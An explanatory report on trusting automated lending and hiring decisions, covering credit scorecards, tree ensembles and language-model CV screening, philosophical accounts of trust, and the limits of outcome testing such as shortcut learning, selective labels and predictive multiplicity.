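# Trusting Automated Decisions: Results, Process and Interpretability in Lending and Hiring

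## How automated lending and hiring decisions are made

Lenders and employers use models to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, or to advise the people who decide. A model here is a rule that turns facts about a person into a number or a label. This report calls that person the decision subject, and calls the lender or employer, which is responsible for the result, the decision-maker. Lenders have scored borrowers statistically for decades, but software that reads and judges a whole résumé is much newer. Often the decision-maker can't explain how the model reached its answer, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some think a good record under thorough testing is enough reason to rely on a model. Others reply that a model can be right most of the time for reasons nobody would accept.

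### A loan application

A loan applicant fills in a form with her income and employment. The lender adds what it knows from her existing accounts and buys a report from a data supplier, usually a credit bureau. Credit bureaus collect records of debts and repayments from many lenders, and some, such as SCHUFA in Germany, also sell a finished score. A model combines all this information into a number that estimates how likely she is to repay. The lender compares that number with a cut-off and approves the application, refuses it, or passes it to a loan officer.

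Take an invented lender whose model uses only three facts:

z = 1.5 + 0.03 × income (in thousands) − 2 × share of credit limit used − 0.7 × missed payments

Here z is the log-odds of repayment, or the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that she repays divided by the probability that she does not. The lender converts z to a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^−z) and approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.80, which means odds of at least four to one and a z of at least 1.386.

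An applicant has an income of 40, uses 0.6 of her credit limit and has one missed payment on record. Her income adds 1.2 to the starting value of 1.5, her use of credit subtracts 1.2, and the missed payment subtracts 0.7. So z = 0.8, her estimated probability of repaying is 0.69, and the lender refuses her.

An analyst estimates the weights from past loans by finding the values that make the actual repayments and defaults most probable under the model. The lender chooses the cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to accept. If the lender set the cut-off at 0.65, the same applicant would get her loan with the same score.

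How much of a lending decision is automated depends on the loan. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 of them. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which collects the banks' own accounts, reports that software often handles small retail loans by itself, while for other loans a model advises and a person decides. The banks use "human in the loop" to mean different things, and at some of them the person only explains the decision to customers who ask.

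### A job application

Hiring has more stages, and the early ones remove the most people. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the process may start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and a wrong answer ends the application. Software may then score and rank CVs, run games or psychometric tests, or score interview transcripts. One company in the ICO's examples receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and gives a personality test to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

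When a language model screens CVs, the steps roughly match the design in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). The system takes in the application and prepares the text. The employer supplies the job requirements, the screening rules (how the assessment determines who advances) and the permissions (who may waive a requirement). The model compares the application with the requirements and returns a score, a pass or fail, a rating for each qualification or a ranking against other candidates. The system stores the result, then a recruiter reviews it or the system applies a further rule. There is still a cut-off, but it may be set by rank, such as the top fifty candidates, in which case an applicant's result depends on who else applied.

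Many rejected applicants probably never reach a recruiter. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, including employers who believe their tools only give advice. Its evidence came from employers who volunteered to talk, not from an audit, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) covers a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by the hiring platform Greenhouse, which found that AI filters now account for the vast majority of rejections. Greenhouse promotes AI interviews as the solution, so the finding calls for some caution.

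### Who else is involved

Decision-makers often use models built by an outside vendor, though lenders and employers differ in how much they do so. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops had built their own credit models, with some outside data and software. The closest figure for hiring tools comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 financial firms. Third parties supplied 65% of the firms' AI applications in human resources, compared with a third of their AI applications overall. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, which the Bank attributed largely to the use of third-party models. An employer that rents its screening tool may understand it no better than the applicant does.

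Finance firms, AI vendors and regulators also disagree about who should answer for a bad result. In a worldwide survey of all three groups for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case. In hiring, applicants have taken the question to court by suing the software vendors Workday and Eightfold.

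The last party is the supervisor, the public body that checks the decision-maker. Bank supervisors inspect banks routinely. Employers mostly deal with data protection and discrimination regulators, which check on them less regularly.

### The kinds of model in use

The invented lender's formula is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Multiplying everything in the sum by 100 gives a points table that a clerk could apply by hand. Each applicant starts with 150 points, gains 3 for every thousand of income, loses 2 for every percentage point of her credit limit in use and 70 for every missed payment, and needs 139 to pass. The refused applicant has 80. Capco, a consultancy, attributes the long dominance of logistic regression in credit scoring to its readability, its acceptance by regulators and its simplicity in operation.

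Nobody seems to have a good count of how many lenders still use it, partly because surveys ask about "AI" and these models may fall outside the term. Experian's *The ML divide in credit risk* (2025) explicitly excludes traditional scorecards from its definition of machine learning. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues note in *AI's impact on banking* (2025) that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act. The ECB's workshops show that banks tend to run newer models alongside their older tools, at least at first, and regard the pairing as extra assurance.

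The newer credit models are mostly ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of questions about a borrower. For example, a tree might check whether she uses more than half of her credit limit and, if so, whether she has missed a payment. If she has, it takes 0.04 off her score. A single tree is crude, so the software builds hundreds. In a random forest, the software trains each tree on a different random sample of past loans and averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, it trains each new tree to correct the earlier trees' errors and adds up all the corrections.

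An advantage of an ensemble is that the effect of one fact can depend on the others. The invented lender's formula always subtracts 0.7 for a missed payment. An ensemble might subtract almost nothing for someone who barely uses her credit and a great deal for someone close to her limit, which may well be closer to how borrowers behave. But no single number then describes the effect of a missed payment.

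Singh and colleagues report that tree-based models were the main AI method for credit scoring among the 13 workshop banks, though they warn against generalising from this sample. Gradient boosting was also the most common model type in the Bank of England's survey, at 32% of all AI applications, but that figure covers all of financial firms' activities, not only lending. Only a minority of large euro-area banks used AI for credit scoring. Ten of the workshop banks did, and the ECB says they made up about 67% of the supervised banks that reported having such systems in production. This implies that about 15 of the 110 banks in the ECB's 2024 data had them.

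*AutoScreen-FW* (2026) notes that résumé screening has also used random forests. More recently, it has begun to use language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions. Instead of fitting weights to its own past hires, an employer can describe what it wants in ordinary language, attach the résumé and ask for a judgment. The model computes that judgment using billions of numbers, none of which represents anything like "years of experience".

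How an employer asks a language model to judge applicants also affects the result. Roy and colleagues gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and asked for judgments in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments. When the models compared two résumés, the order in which they appeared significantly affected which one the models chose. Two employers could therefore get different shortlists from the same model and applicants if one asked for scores and the other for comparisons.

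Estimates of how many employers screen with AI vary widely. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals by SHRM, the field's professional body, 27% reported AI use in recruiting. The vendor iCIMS (2026) surveyed over 400 people in US recruitment and found that 69% of companies used AI in hiring in some capacity, but only 18% used it broadly. Greenhouse's figure, cited in TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026), is 79% of those who hire. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a claim of roughly 90% of employers but qualifies it with "allegedly".

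The figures vary partly because the surveys had different respondents. The higher figures come from companies that sell hiring software, while SHRM's sample includes many small organisations. Confusion over definitions also contributes, since 58% of the recruitment leaders in the iCIMS survey were unclear about the difference between AI and automation. SHRM's 27% is probably the safest figure for organisations. An applicant's chance of encountering such a tool is likely higher, because 60% of extra-large organisations in the SHRM survey use AI somewhere in human resources and large employers receive the most applications. None of these figures separates language models from older matching software.

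Lenders have so far made little use of language models in credit scoring. No bank in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for this purpose, and the banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. Language models may be entering lending through other tasks, though. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now use AI to draft memos on business loans as well as to score borrowers.

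### Why the route to the answer is hidden

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose steps from input to output are hidden from the person who must judge it, or too complex for that person to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and complexity that even the model's builders cannot follow. The distinction matters because addressing one source does not address the others.

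Suppose the invented lender keeps its formula secret for fear that competitors will copy it or applicants will game it. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who promises confidentiality. Now suppose the lender publishes the formula, but the refused applicant has never heard of log-odds. She needs some teaching or a plain translation, which the points table mostly provides, and more disclosure will not help her. Finally, suppose the lender replaces the formula with 800 trees and publishes them all. A statistician can read any single tree, but neither the statistician nor the person who trained the trees can hold the combined effect of all 800 in mind. The lender can then return to a simpler model, compute a summary of the complicated one, or test the results without trying to follow how the model reaches them.

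Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when only the affected person cannot see the reasons and the institution could find them out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know them either, and "deep" when the experts could not know them. This classification shows more clearly than Burrell's causes that one model can be clear to its vendor but opaque to both the employer who rents it and the applicant. Müller also points out that a refused applicant who asks "why?" usually wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just its cause.

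The two technical remedies for complexity are interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model uses a rule that a person can read and apply, such as the invented lender's formula or its points table. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes afterwards. For the 800 trees, it might be a list of the facts that counted most against the applicant, with the missed payment first. This list is separate from the rule that produced her refusal and may not describe it correctly. Even so, 81% of the firms using AI in the Bank of England's survey had at least one such explanation method.

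Both remedies aim at process evidence, which is evidence about how a system reaches its results: which inputs it uses, and by what rule or mechanism. Testing yields outcome evidence, which comes from the results themselves, such as accuracy, error rates and differences between groups. For the invented lender, the weight of −0.7 on each missed payment is process evidence. A finding that about 69 of every 100 borrowers with a score like hers went on to repay would be outcome evidence. (The lender would have to have lent to some of them to find out.)

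Regulators ask for process evidence more often than firms supply it. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, while 50% of the industry had adopted at least one explainable-AI method. In its workshops, the ECB found that banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Others could name the risk factors behind an output but could not explain the detailed process.

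## Trust, reliance and warranted trust

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave as expected, as people do with chairs, bus timetables and the weather. Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves more than reliance, and they point to how people react when things go wrong. A person can reasonably feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a chair collapses.

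### What trust adds to reliance

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from mere reliance by its dependence on another's good will. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had never depended on his caring about them. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. Trust and reliance often occur together. A shopper can rely on a grocer's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

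A loan applicant can rely on a lender's concern for profit in the same way. A lender loses money when it turns away good payers, so she can expect it to try to tell them from bad ones. But this protects her only as long as correcting a mistake about her is worth the cost to the lender, and few people think a lender feels goodwill towards an applicant it doesn't know.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley dropped the requirement of good will. On her account, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. If a man always brings too much lunch and a colleague eats the leftovers, she relies on him but does not trust him, because he never committed to feeding her. If the two have come to plan their lunches together, she can feel betrayed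 when he brings nothing. Distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but declining to rely on them to keep it. In an example from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a doctor who suggests an alternative to opioids gives his patient no cause for distrust, because he has no commitment to prescribe them.

An account of trust based on commitment fits lenders and employers better than one based on good will. A lender does not commit to lending to everyone who applies, so a refusal does not by itself betray anyone. But if the lender has told applicants that it judges them only on their finances, and its model also lowers scores for certain postcodes, it has broken a commitment, even to an applicant it would have refused on her finances alone. Trusting a decision-maker, in this sense, means believing that it has committed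 to judging applicants in a certain way and relying on it to do so.

Trust is not good in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who discussed trust in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), argues that people should aim to place it well, by trusting the trustworthy and refusing trust to others. Increasing trust is a poor goal if some of it goes to people who don't deserve it.

Under Baier's moral test, a trust relationship should survive each side learning what the other relies on. Suppose an employer gets long, careful applications because applicants assume that a recruiter will read them, but software rejects most of them before a recruiter sees them. The employer relies on the applicants' ignorance, and the relationship would not survive their finding out. Baier accepted that some ignorance is proper, such as the public's ignorance of what national security officers do.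 A lender that hides its formula to stop applicants from gaming it might claim a similar exception.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

A scoring model has neither good will nor commitments, which suggests that nobody can trust one. In a 1996 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Jones wrote that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, because only things with wills can have good will. She used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and she allowed for artificial agents. A points table is plainly not an agent, but her wording leaves more room to argue that a language model is one.

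One reply is that an applicant who says she trusts the model really trusts the people and institutions behind it. Bennett (2023) notes in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett thinks it can, provided that trust rests on a favourable view of how the group reasons about what to do, and especially of its commitments. This account seems workable for a lender that builds its own model, but it is harder to apply when an employer rents software. The employer may promise applicants a fair assessment, and the vendor has obligations to the employer under a sales contract, but perhaps nobody has promised the applicant anything about what the model does with her CV.

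In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) still apply the word "trust" to machines, arguing that people attribute intentions to AI systems and so do more than rely on them. This claim describes how people see machines and doesn't show that machines have commitments. It also doesn't fit many credit models, since hardly anyone attributes intentions to a points table. The useful part of their paper is its account of when a system deserves trust, which applies to reliance with little change.

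### When trust is warranted

The account starts from vulnerability: a person can trust a system only if she thinks it could, but need not, produce an outcome she doesn't want. A loan officer might end up with a borrower who defaults, and an applicant might be refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, because someone who is already confident of the answer runs no such risk.

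The goal of trust is anticipation, which here means being able to count on certain behaviour despite the risk. The account calls that behaviour a "contract", written or not, and holds that any discussion of trust must make the contract explicit. A contract might be that the model gives correct answers, that it does not discriminate by race or that it keeps data private. The contract also depends on context, since a medical model may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on others. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, so the same model can be trustworthy to one contract and not to another.

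Trust is warranted when this trustworthiness causes it. A person's trust therefore passes the test if it would change when the model's ability to keep the contract changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the invented lender's applicants trust its decisions because the website is elegant. If an engineer replaced the formula with a random number generator and left the website alone, their trust would not change. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even while the formula worked well. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this experimentally by measuring people's trust, damaging or improving the model, and then measuring their trust again.

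Trust in a model's correctness turns out to be less simple than it sounds, which Jacovi and colleagues show with a model whose accuracy is no better than chance. Their example can be filled in with invented numbers. A credit model predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants will repay, and it gets 500 right. A loan officer who knows only this has no reason to consult it. Then an analysis reveals that the model is right about 400 of the 500 applicants with salaries but only 100 of the 500 who are self-employed. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but the officer now knows when to expect a correct answer. She can use the predictions for salaried applicants, where they are right 80% of the time, and ignore the rest. (She could even reverse the rest, and be right 80% of the time there too.)

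Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Good average accuracy is not enough. They credit an explanation with revealing the pattern, but in the invented case a table of accuracy by type of employment would also reveal it, and that is outcome evidence. The example is therefore a better argument for predictability than for looking inside the model. Knowing the pattern also helps the loan officer more than the people she judges. A self-employed applicant who learns that the model is usually wrong about people like her gains warranted distrust.

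### Where warranted trust comes from

Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the observable reasoning process. A patient trusts a doctor in this way when the doctor cites respectable studies to support a claim. Intrinsic trust in a model requires that the user understand its true reasoning process and that this process match what the user already regards as sound.

An explanation does not guarantee either condition. An explanation that is easy to follow but false gives the user no understanding of the true process. A small decision tree is easy to follow and true, but a lay reader who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in that field gains no intrinsic trust from it. Understanding can also lower trust, as when an applicant reads a points table and finds that it penalises her postcode. The user doesn't have to follow every detail, though. Someone who is sure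 that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to the right answer can ask just for evidence on whether the system uses it.

Trust is extrinsic when it comes from observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. The evidence may be an expert's opinion or the system's results, either in use or on a test set of cases with known answers. The evaluated cases have to resemble future ones, and the measure has to capture the contract. A contract of fairness is hard to capture because fairness has several formal measures and no system can satisfy them all. Computational reliabilism, a philosophical defence of relying on well-tested opaque systems, depends mainly on this kind of evidence.

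### The applicant who had no choice

Jacovi and colleagues apply their account to loan applicants only "if they have a choice" about using the model. Many applicants don't have that choice. They can go to another bank, but it may buy the same bureau score. Baier described people in unjust or coercive systems who have to leave what they value exposed, and so act as if they trusted while feeling proper distrust. A milder version of this can occur even when lending is fair, so a completed application is very little evidence that the applicant trusts the lender.

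An applicant can still ask whether the lender deserves trust. The philosopher Kelsall rejects the idea that trust requires reliance, and treats trust as the belief that the other party would keep a commitment if one relied on it to do so. The applicant can have or lack that belief whether or not she chose the system.

An applicant's trust in a model is hard to warrant. She usually can't see the model's reasoning, which rules out intrinsic trust, and she can't judge its track record from the one decision she sees, her own. She can still rely on an expert, such as an auditor or a regulator, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that deciding which expert to believe is a question of trust between people. They also don't extend their definition of warrant to trust in a system's developers, because chance and outside events can keep a person's honest effort from succeeding. A sincere lender can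 therefore have a bad model, so an applicant needs separate evidence about the lender's intentions and the model's abilities.

Even a model that estimates risk correctly can fail to meet the contract that matters to the applicant. Suppose the invented lender's probabilities are exactly right, so that 69 of every 100 applicants with the refused applicant's score would repay. The lender still refuses all 100. The model meets the lender's contract, which is to estimate risk correctly, but not the applicant's, under which people who would repay get their loans. More testing of the probabilities won't change this. The most the lender could honestly promise her is probably something narrower, such as correct data, relevant criteria and the same cut-off for everyone.

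### Feeling fairly treated

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people judge the procedures used on them. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker reported laboratory experiments with simulated legal disputes. Participants, including those who lost, tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the two sides controlled the presentation of evidence than when the decision-maker did. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it helped them get a fair result. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also value a hearing and polite treatment for their own sake, as signs that the group respects them.

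A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley separated the two explanations. Students did a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

This helps a lender that wants contented applicants, but it is poor evidence that the lender's decisions deserve trust. Suppose the missed payment on the refused applicant's record belongs to someone else. If she can say so before the lender scores her, and someone corrects the record, her z rises from 0.8 to 1.5 and she gets the loan. If she makes the same complaint in a comment box that nobody reads, she may well feel better treated, but her z stays at 0.8.

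Descriptions of a process can have a similar effect. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people rate written scenarios in which AI decided, or helped a person decide, a prison sentence or a meal plan. Participants gave higher trust ratings when they were told the model was interpretable, or were promised information about how it had been trained and tested. But they never saw a model. They read that someone could examine it and understand its decisions, but did not gain that understanding themselves. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists who were given real explanations developed unwarranted trust.

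Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, asked people for their reasons. More than 450 respondents from over 30 countries compared eight pairs of invented systems, such as a restaurant recommender and an investment adviser, and said which they would sooner trust. From about 3,000 written answers, Inie drew four lines of reasoning:

- A system can't perform as well as a human, so a human should be in charge.
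- People should not trust what they can't question and explain, so experts should check the output.
- Any use of AI calls for caution, especially over privacy and the harm a failure could do.
- Many real problems are too messy for an algorithm, so simpler tasks and data deserve more trust.

The word "fair" appeared only three times. This may be weak evidence about rejected applicants, because respondents answered as users of the systems, and none of the systems made lending or hiring decisions. Inie also warns that people may care about fairness without using the word.

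Some of the reasons were mistaken. Many respondents preferred a driverless bus to a driverless truck because they assumed the bus would have a driver. Inie had also written several descriptions of each system, some without fashionable AI terms. One description called a system's neural networks "weighted networks", and a respondent judged that system more likely to be accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks.

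## Why good results may not be enough

Extrinsic trust is only as good as the test behind it. Lenders and employers usually test a model by holding back some past cases, running the model on them and counting how often its answers match what happened. The argument that this is not enough has four premises:

1. Two models can give the same results on the tested cases by different processes, and then give different results on other cases.
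2. Lenders and employers use models on people and in conditions that their tests did not cover.
3. In lending and hiring, nobody ever sees many of the outcomes that would show whether a decision was right.
4. A good average does not show that the decision about a particular person was right.

If all four premises hold, the usual evidence about outcomes is not enough by itself to justify trust in an automated decision. Premises 1 and 2 are needed together, because a difference between two models on an untested case does no harm if no such case comes up. Premises 3 and 4 would be a problem even if the future were exactly like the past.

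### Premise 1: the same results can come from different processes

A famous horse called Hans appeared to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, a careful examination showed that he was responding to subtle expressions on the questioner's face and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their face. Researchers now call a model a "Clever Hans" when it gets right answers from a cue its builders never intended it to use.

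*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares an older type of image classifier with a neural network on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The researchers then used heatmaps to show how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the bottom left corner for the older model. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source. Removing the tag weakened the older model's answer considerably and hardly changed the neural network's. Adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse.

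The ordinary test missed this because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. The neural network had a different fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that software had added to make the pictures square.

A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose nearly all the invented lender's past borrowers with missed payments had applied at a branch, and nearly everyone else had applied online. A model that takes points off for missed payments and one that takes points off for applying at a branch would do about equally well in the test. If the lender then closed its branches, the second model would start approving people with missed payments.

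Two models trained in the same way can still behave differently. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, varied arbitrary choices like the seed in systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. The resulting models did equally well on data held back from training, but differed on tests of behaviour that matters in real use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data.

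Underspecification is different from a case in which the data mislead every model alike. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Training any model for accuracy on those pictures would have encouraged it to use the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, the data may allow a sound model, but the builder can't tell from the test whether she has one.

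More recent work suggests that even a perfect test is not enough if it covers only one set of conditions. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for equally good models that work differently, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that certain decision-making programs behaved identically in a given environment. The programs still relied on different inputs, and their behaviour diverged when the environment changed.

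Testers can respond by testing more widely. They can measure results separately for different groups, test on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes, as with the tag on the Ferrari. D'Amour and colleagues call all of these stress tests.

Splitting results by group can reveal a lot, but the tester has to choose the right split. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened using online games. Across all jobs, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. But when the researchers examined each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly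 below 0.8 in about 11% of jobs, and those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

So premise 1 holds in a weaker form. Any difference in behaviour between two models would show up in some test, but somebody has to think of running it. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought of cutting out the tag only because a heatmap had drawn their attention to it.

### Premise 2: the test does not cover everyone

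A recession can raise defaults among borrowers who look the same on paper as earlier ones. A lender may start to attract people with short credit histories, or an employer may open a job to graduates for the first time.

The model can also cause the change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision rules that, once in use, alter how people behave. If the applicant refused by the invented lender persuades her card company to double her credit limit, the share she uses falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and her z rises from 0.8 to 1.4. This is just enough for a loan, though she owes as much as before. If many applicants do the same, the share of the limit used will predict repayment less well than it did in the test.

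Résumés vary in ways that have little to do with ability. For Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, the test was whether a language model would stick to its decisions when only a résumé's wording, structure and polish changed. They wrote candidate profiles at set levels of competence and turned each profile into several résumés. The model that was best at identifying stronger candidates, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.781 for validity but reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when the presentation changed. An employer that tested it on one style of résumé would have seen only the validity score. (The models were small, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer screeners may well be steadier.)

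The usual safeguard is monitoring. Suppose the invented lender gets 1,000 applications a month and approves 600, expecting 5% of the approved applicants, or 30 people, to default. If the economy worsens and the rate rises to 8%, 48 will default. Chance alone would rarely push the number much above 40, so the lender can detect the change from one month's loans. But if borrowers take a year to default, the lender will have decided another 12,000 applications before it finds out.

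A lender can check much sooner whether its applicants' recorded characteristics have changed, though people with familiar characteristics may still behave in new ways. It can also send unfamiliar cases to a loan officer, but then it needs a reason to trust the officer.

With these precautions, premise 2 is a modest worry for an established loan in a steady market. It remains a serious worry for new products, new groups of applicants and any input that applicants can change without changing their ability to repay. Monitoring is also incomplete, because it can only follow the people the lender approved.

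### Premise 3: nobody sees what the refused would have done

The lender approves 600 of one month's 1,000 applicants, and 570 of those 600 repay, a success rate of 95%. But its records don't show whether the 400 people it refused would have repaid. If all 400 would have defaulted, the lender was right about 970 applicants (570 + 400), or 97%. If all 400 would have repaid, it was right about only 570, or 57%.

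Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be recorded. The two limits always differ by the share of applicants refused, here 40 percentage points, so a lender knows less about its own accuracy when it refuses more people.

Real lenders can have even wider ranges. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, after which 169 of the borrowers defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lending company. For 2012, they cover 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. The same calculation gives these limits:

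| Lender | Applications | Approved | Repaid | Fewest correct decisions | Most correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lender | 1,000 | 600 | 570 | 57% | 97% |
| German bank | 9,780 | 4,000 | 3,831 | 39% | 98% |
| LendingClub, 2012 | 390,644 | 53,367 | 44,723 | 11% | 98% |

The true figures are unlikely to be near the bottom of these ranges, since lenders usually refuse people for reasons related to risk. But records of approved borrowers can't show how far above the bottom the true figures are. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

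Missing outcomes are probably a worse problem in hiring than in lending. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that never occur. A refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere, and a credit bureau may then have a record of whether she repaid. A rejected job applicant never does the job, so there is no performance to record.

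Pymetrics had to work around this. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in its own database. Nobody knew whether those people would have been bad at the job.

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. That assumption can fail if past loan officers acted on something that isn't in the file, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. This method also gives no estimate for types of applicant whom the lender never approves. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that Crook and Banasik tested such corrections in 2004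 and found them valid only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* goes further and concludes that the German bank's data do not determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct.

Some checks on refused applicants don't use outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a scorecard from data on approved applicants for small-business loans in Malaysia and applied it to 264 rejected applicants. The scorecard rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk. It therefore agrees with the earlier refusals, but both could be wrong about the same people.

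A lender could estimate how many of its refusals are correct by approving a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the invented lender gives loans to 50 of the 400, and 20 of them repay. This suggests that about 160 of the 400 would have repaid and that about 240 refusals were correct. The lender's share of correct decisions would be about (570 + 240) / 1,000, or 81%. Allowing for chance in such a small sample, the true figure probably lies between 76% and 86%, a much narrower range than the 57% to 97% possible without the sample.

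The drawback is 30 defaults, as many as the 600 ordinary approvals produced. Some of those borrowers will also be worse off than if the lender had refused them. An employer could do something similar by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its software rejected, but it would have to hire some of them to learn how they perform.

A decision-maker can therefore narrow the gap left by unseen outcomes if it is willing to pay for the experiment. Without one, a lender's records of approved borrowers do little to weaken premise 3, however many it has.

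### Premise 4: a good average does not settle one person's case

Even if the lender somehow knew every outcome, and its model was right about 90% of people, a refused applicant would still want to know whether it was right about her.

Two models can each be correct for 900 of the same 1,000 people and still disagree about as many as 200 of them. The number of disagreements ranges from zero, if both models make the same mistakes, to 200, if their mistakes fall on entirely different people. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that give the same person different decisions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved the general limit: the share of people on whom a model disagrees with the most accurate one can't exceed twice the most accurate model's error rate, plus any extra error allowed for the other model.

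Their simplest example has 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four models gets a different group wrong and the other three right. All four models are 75% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, but the choice determines which 25 people get the wrong answer.

Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate models disagree when predicting reoffending from real records of criminal defendants. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within 1% of the best one's accuracy would have changed the prediction, a measure they call ambiguity.

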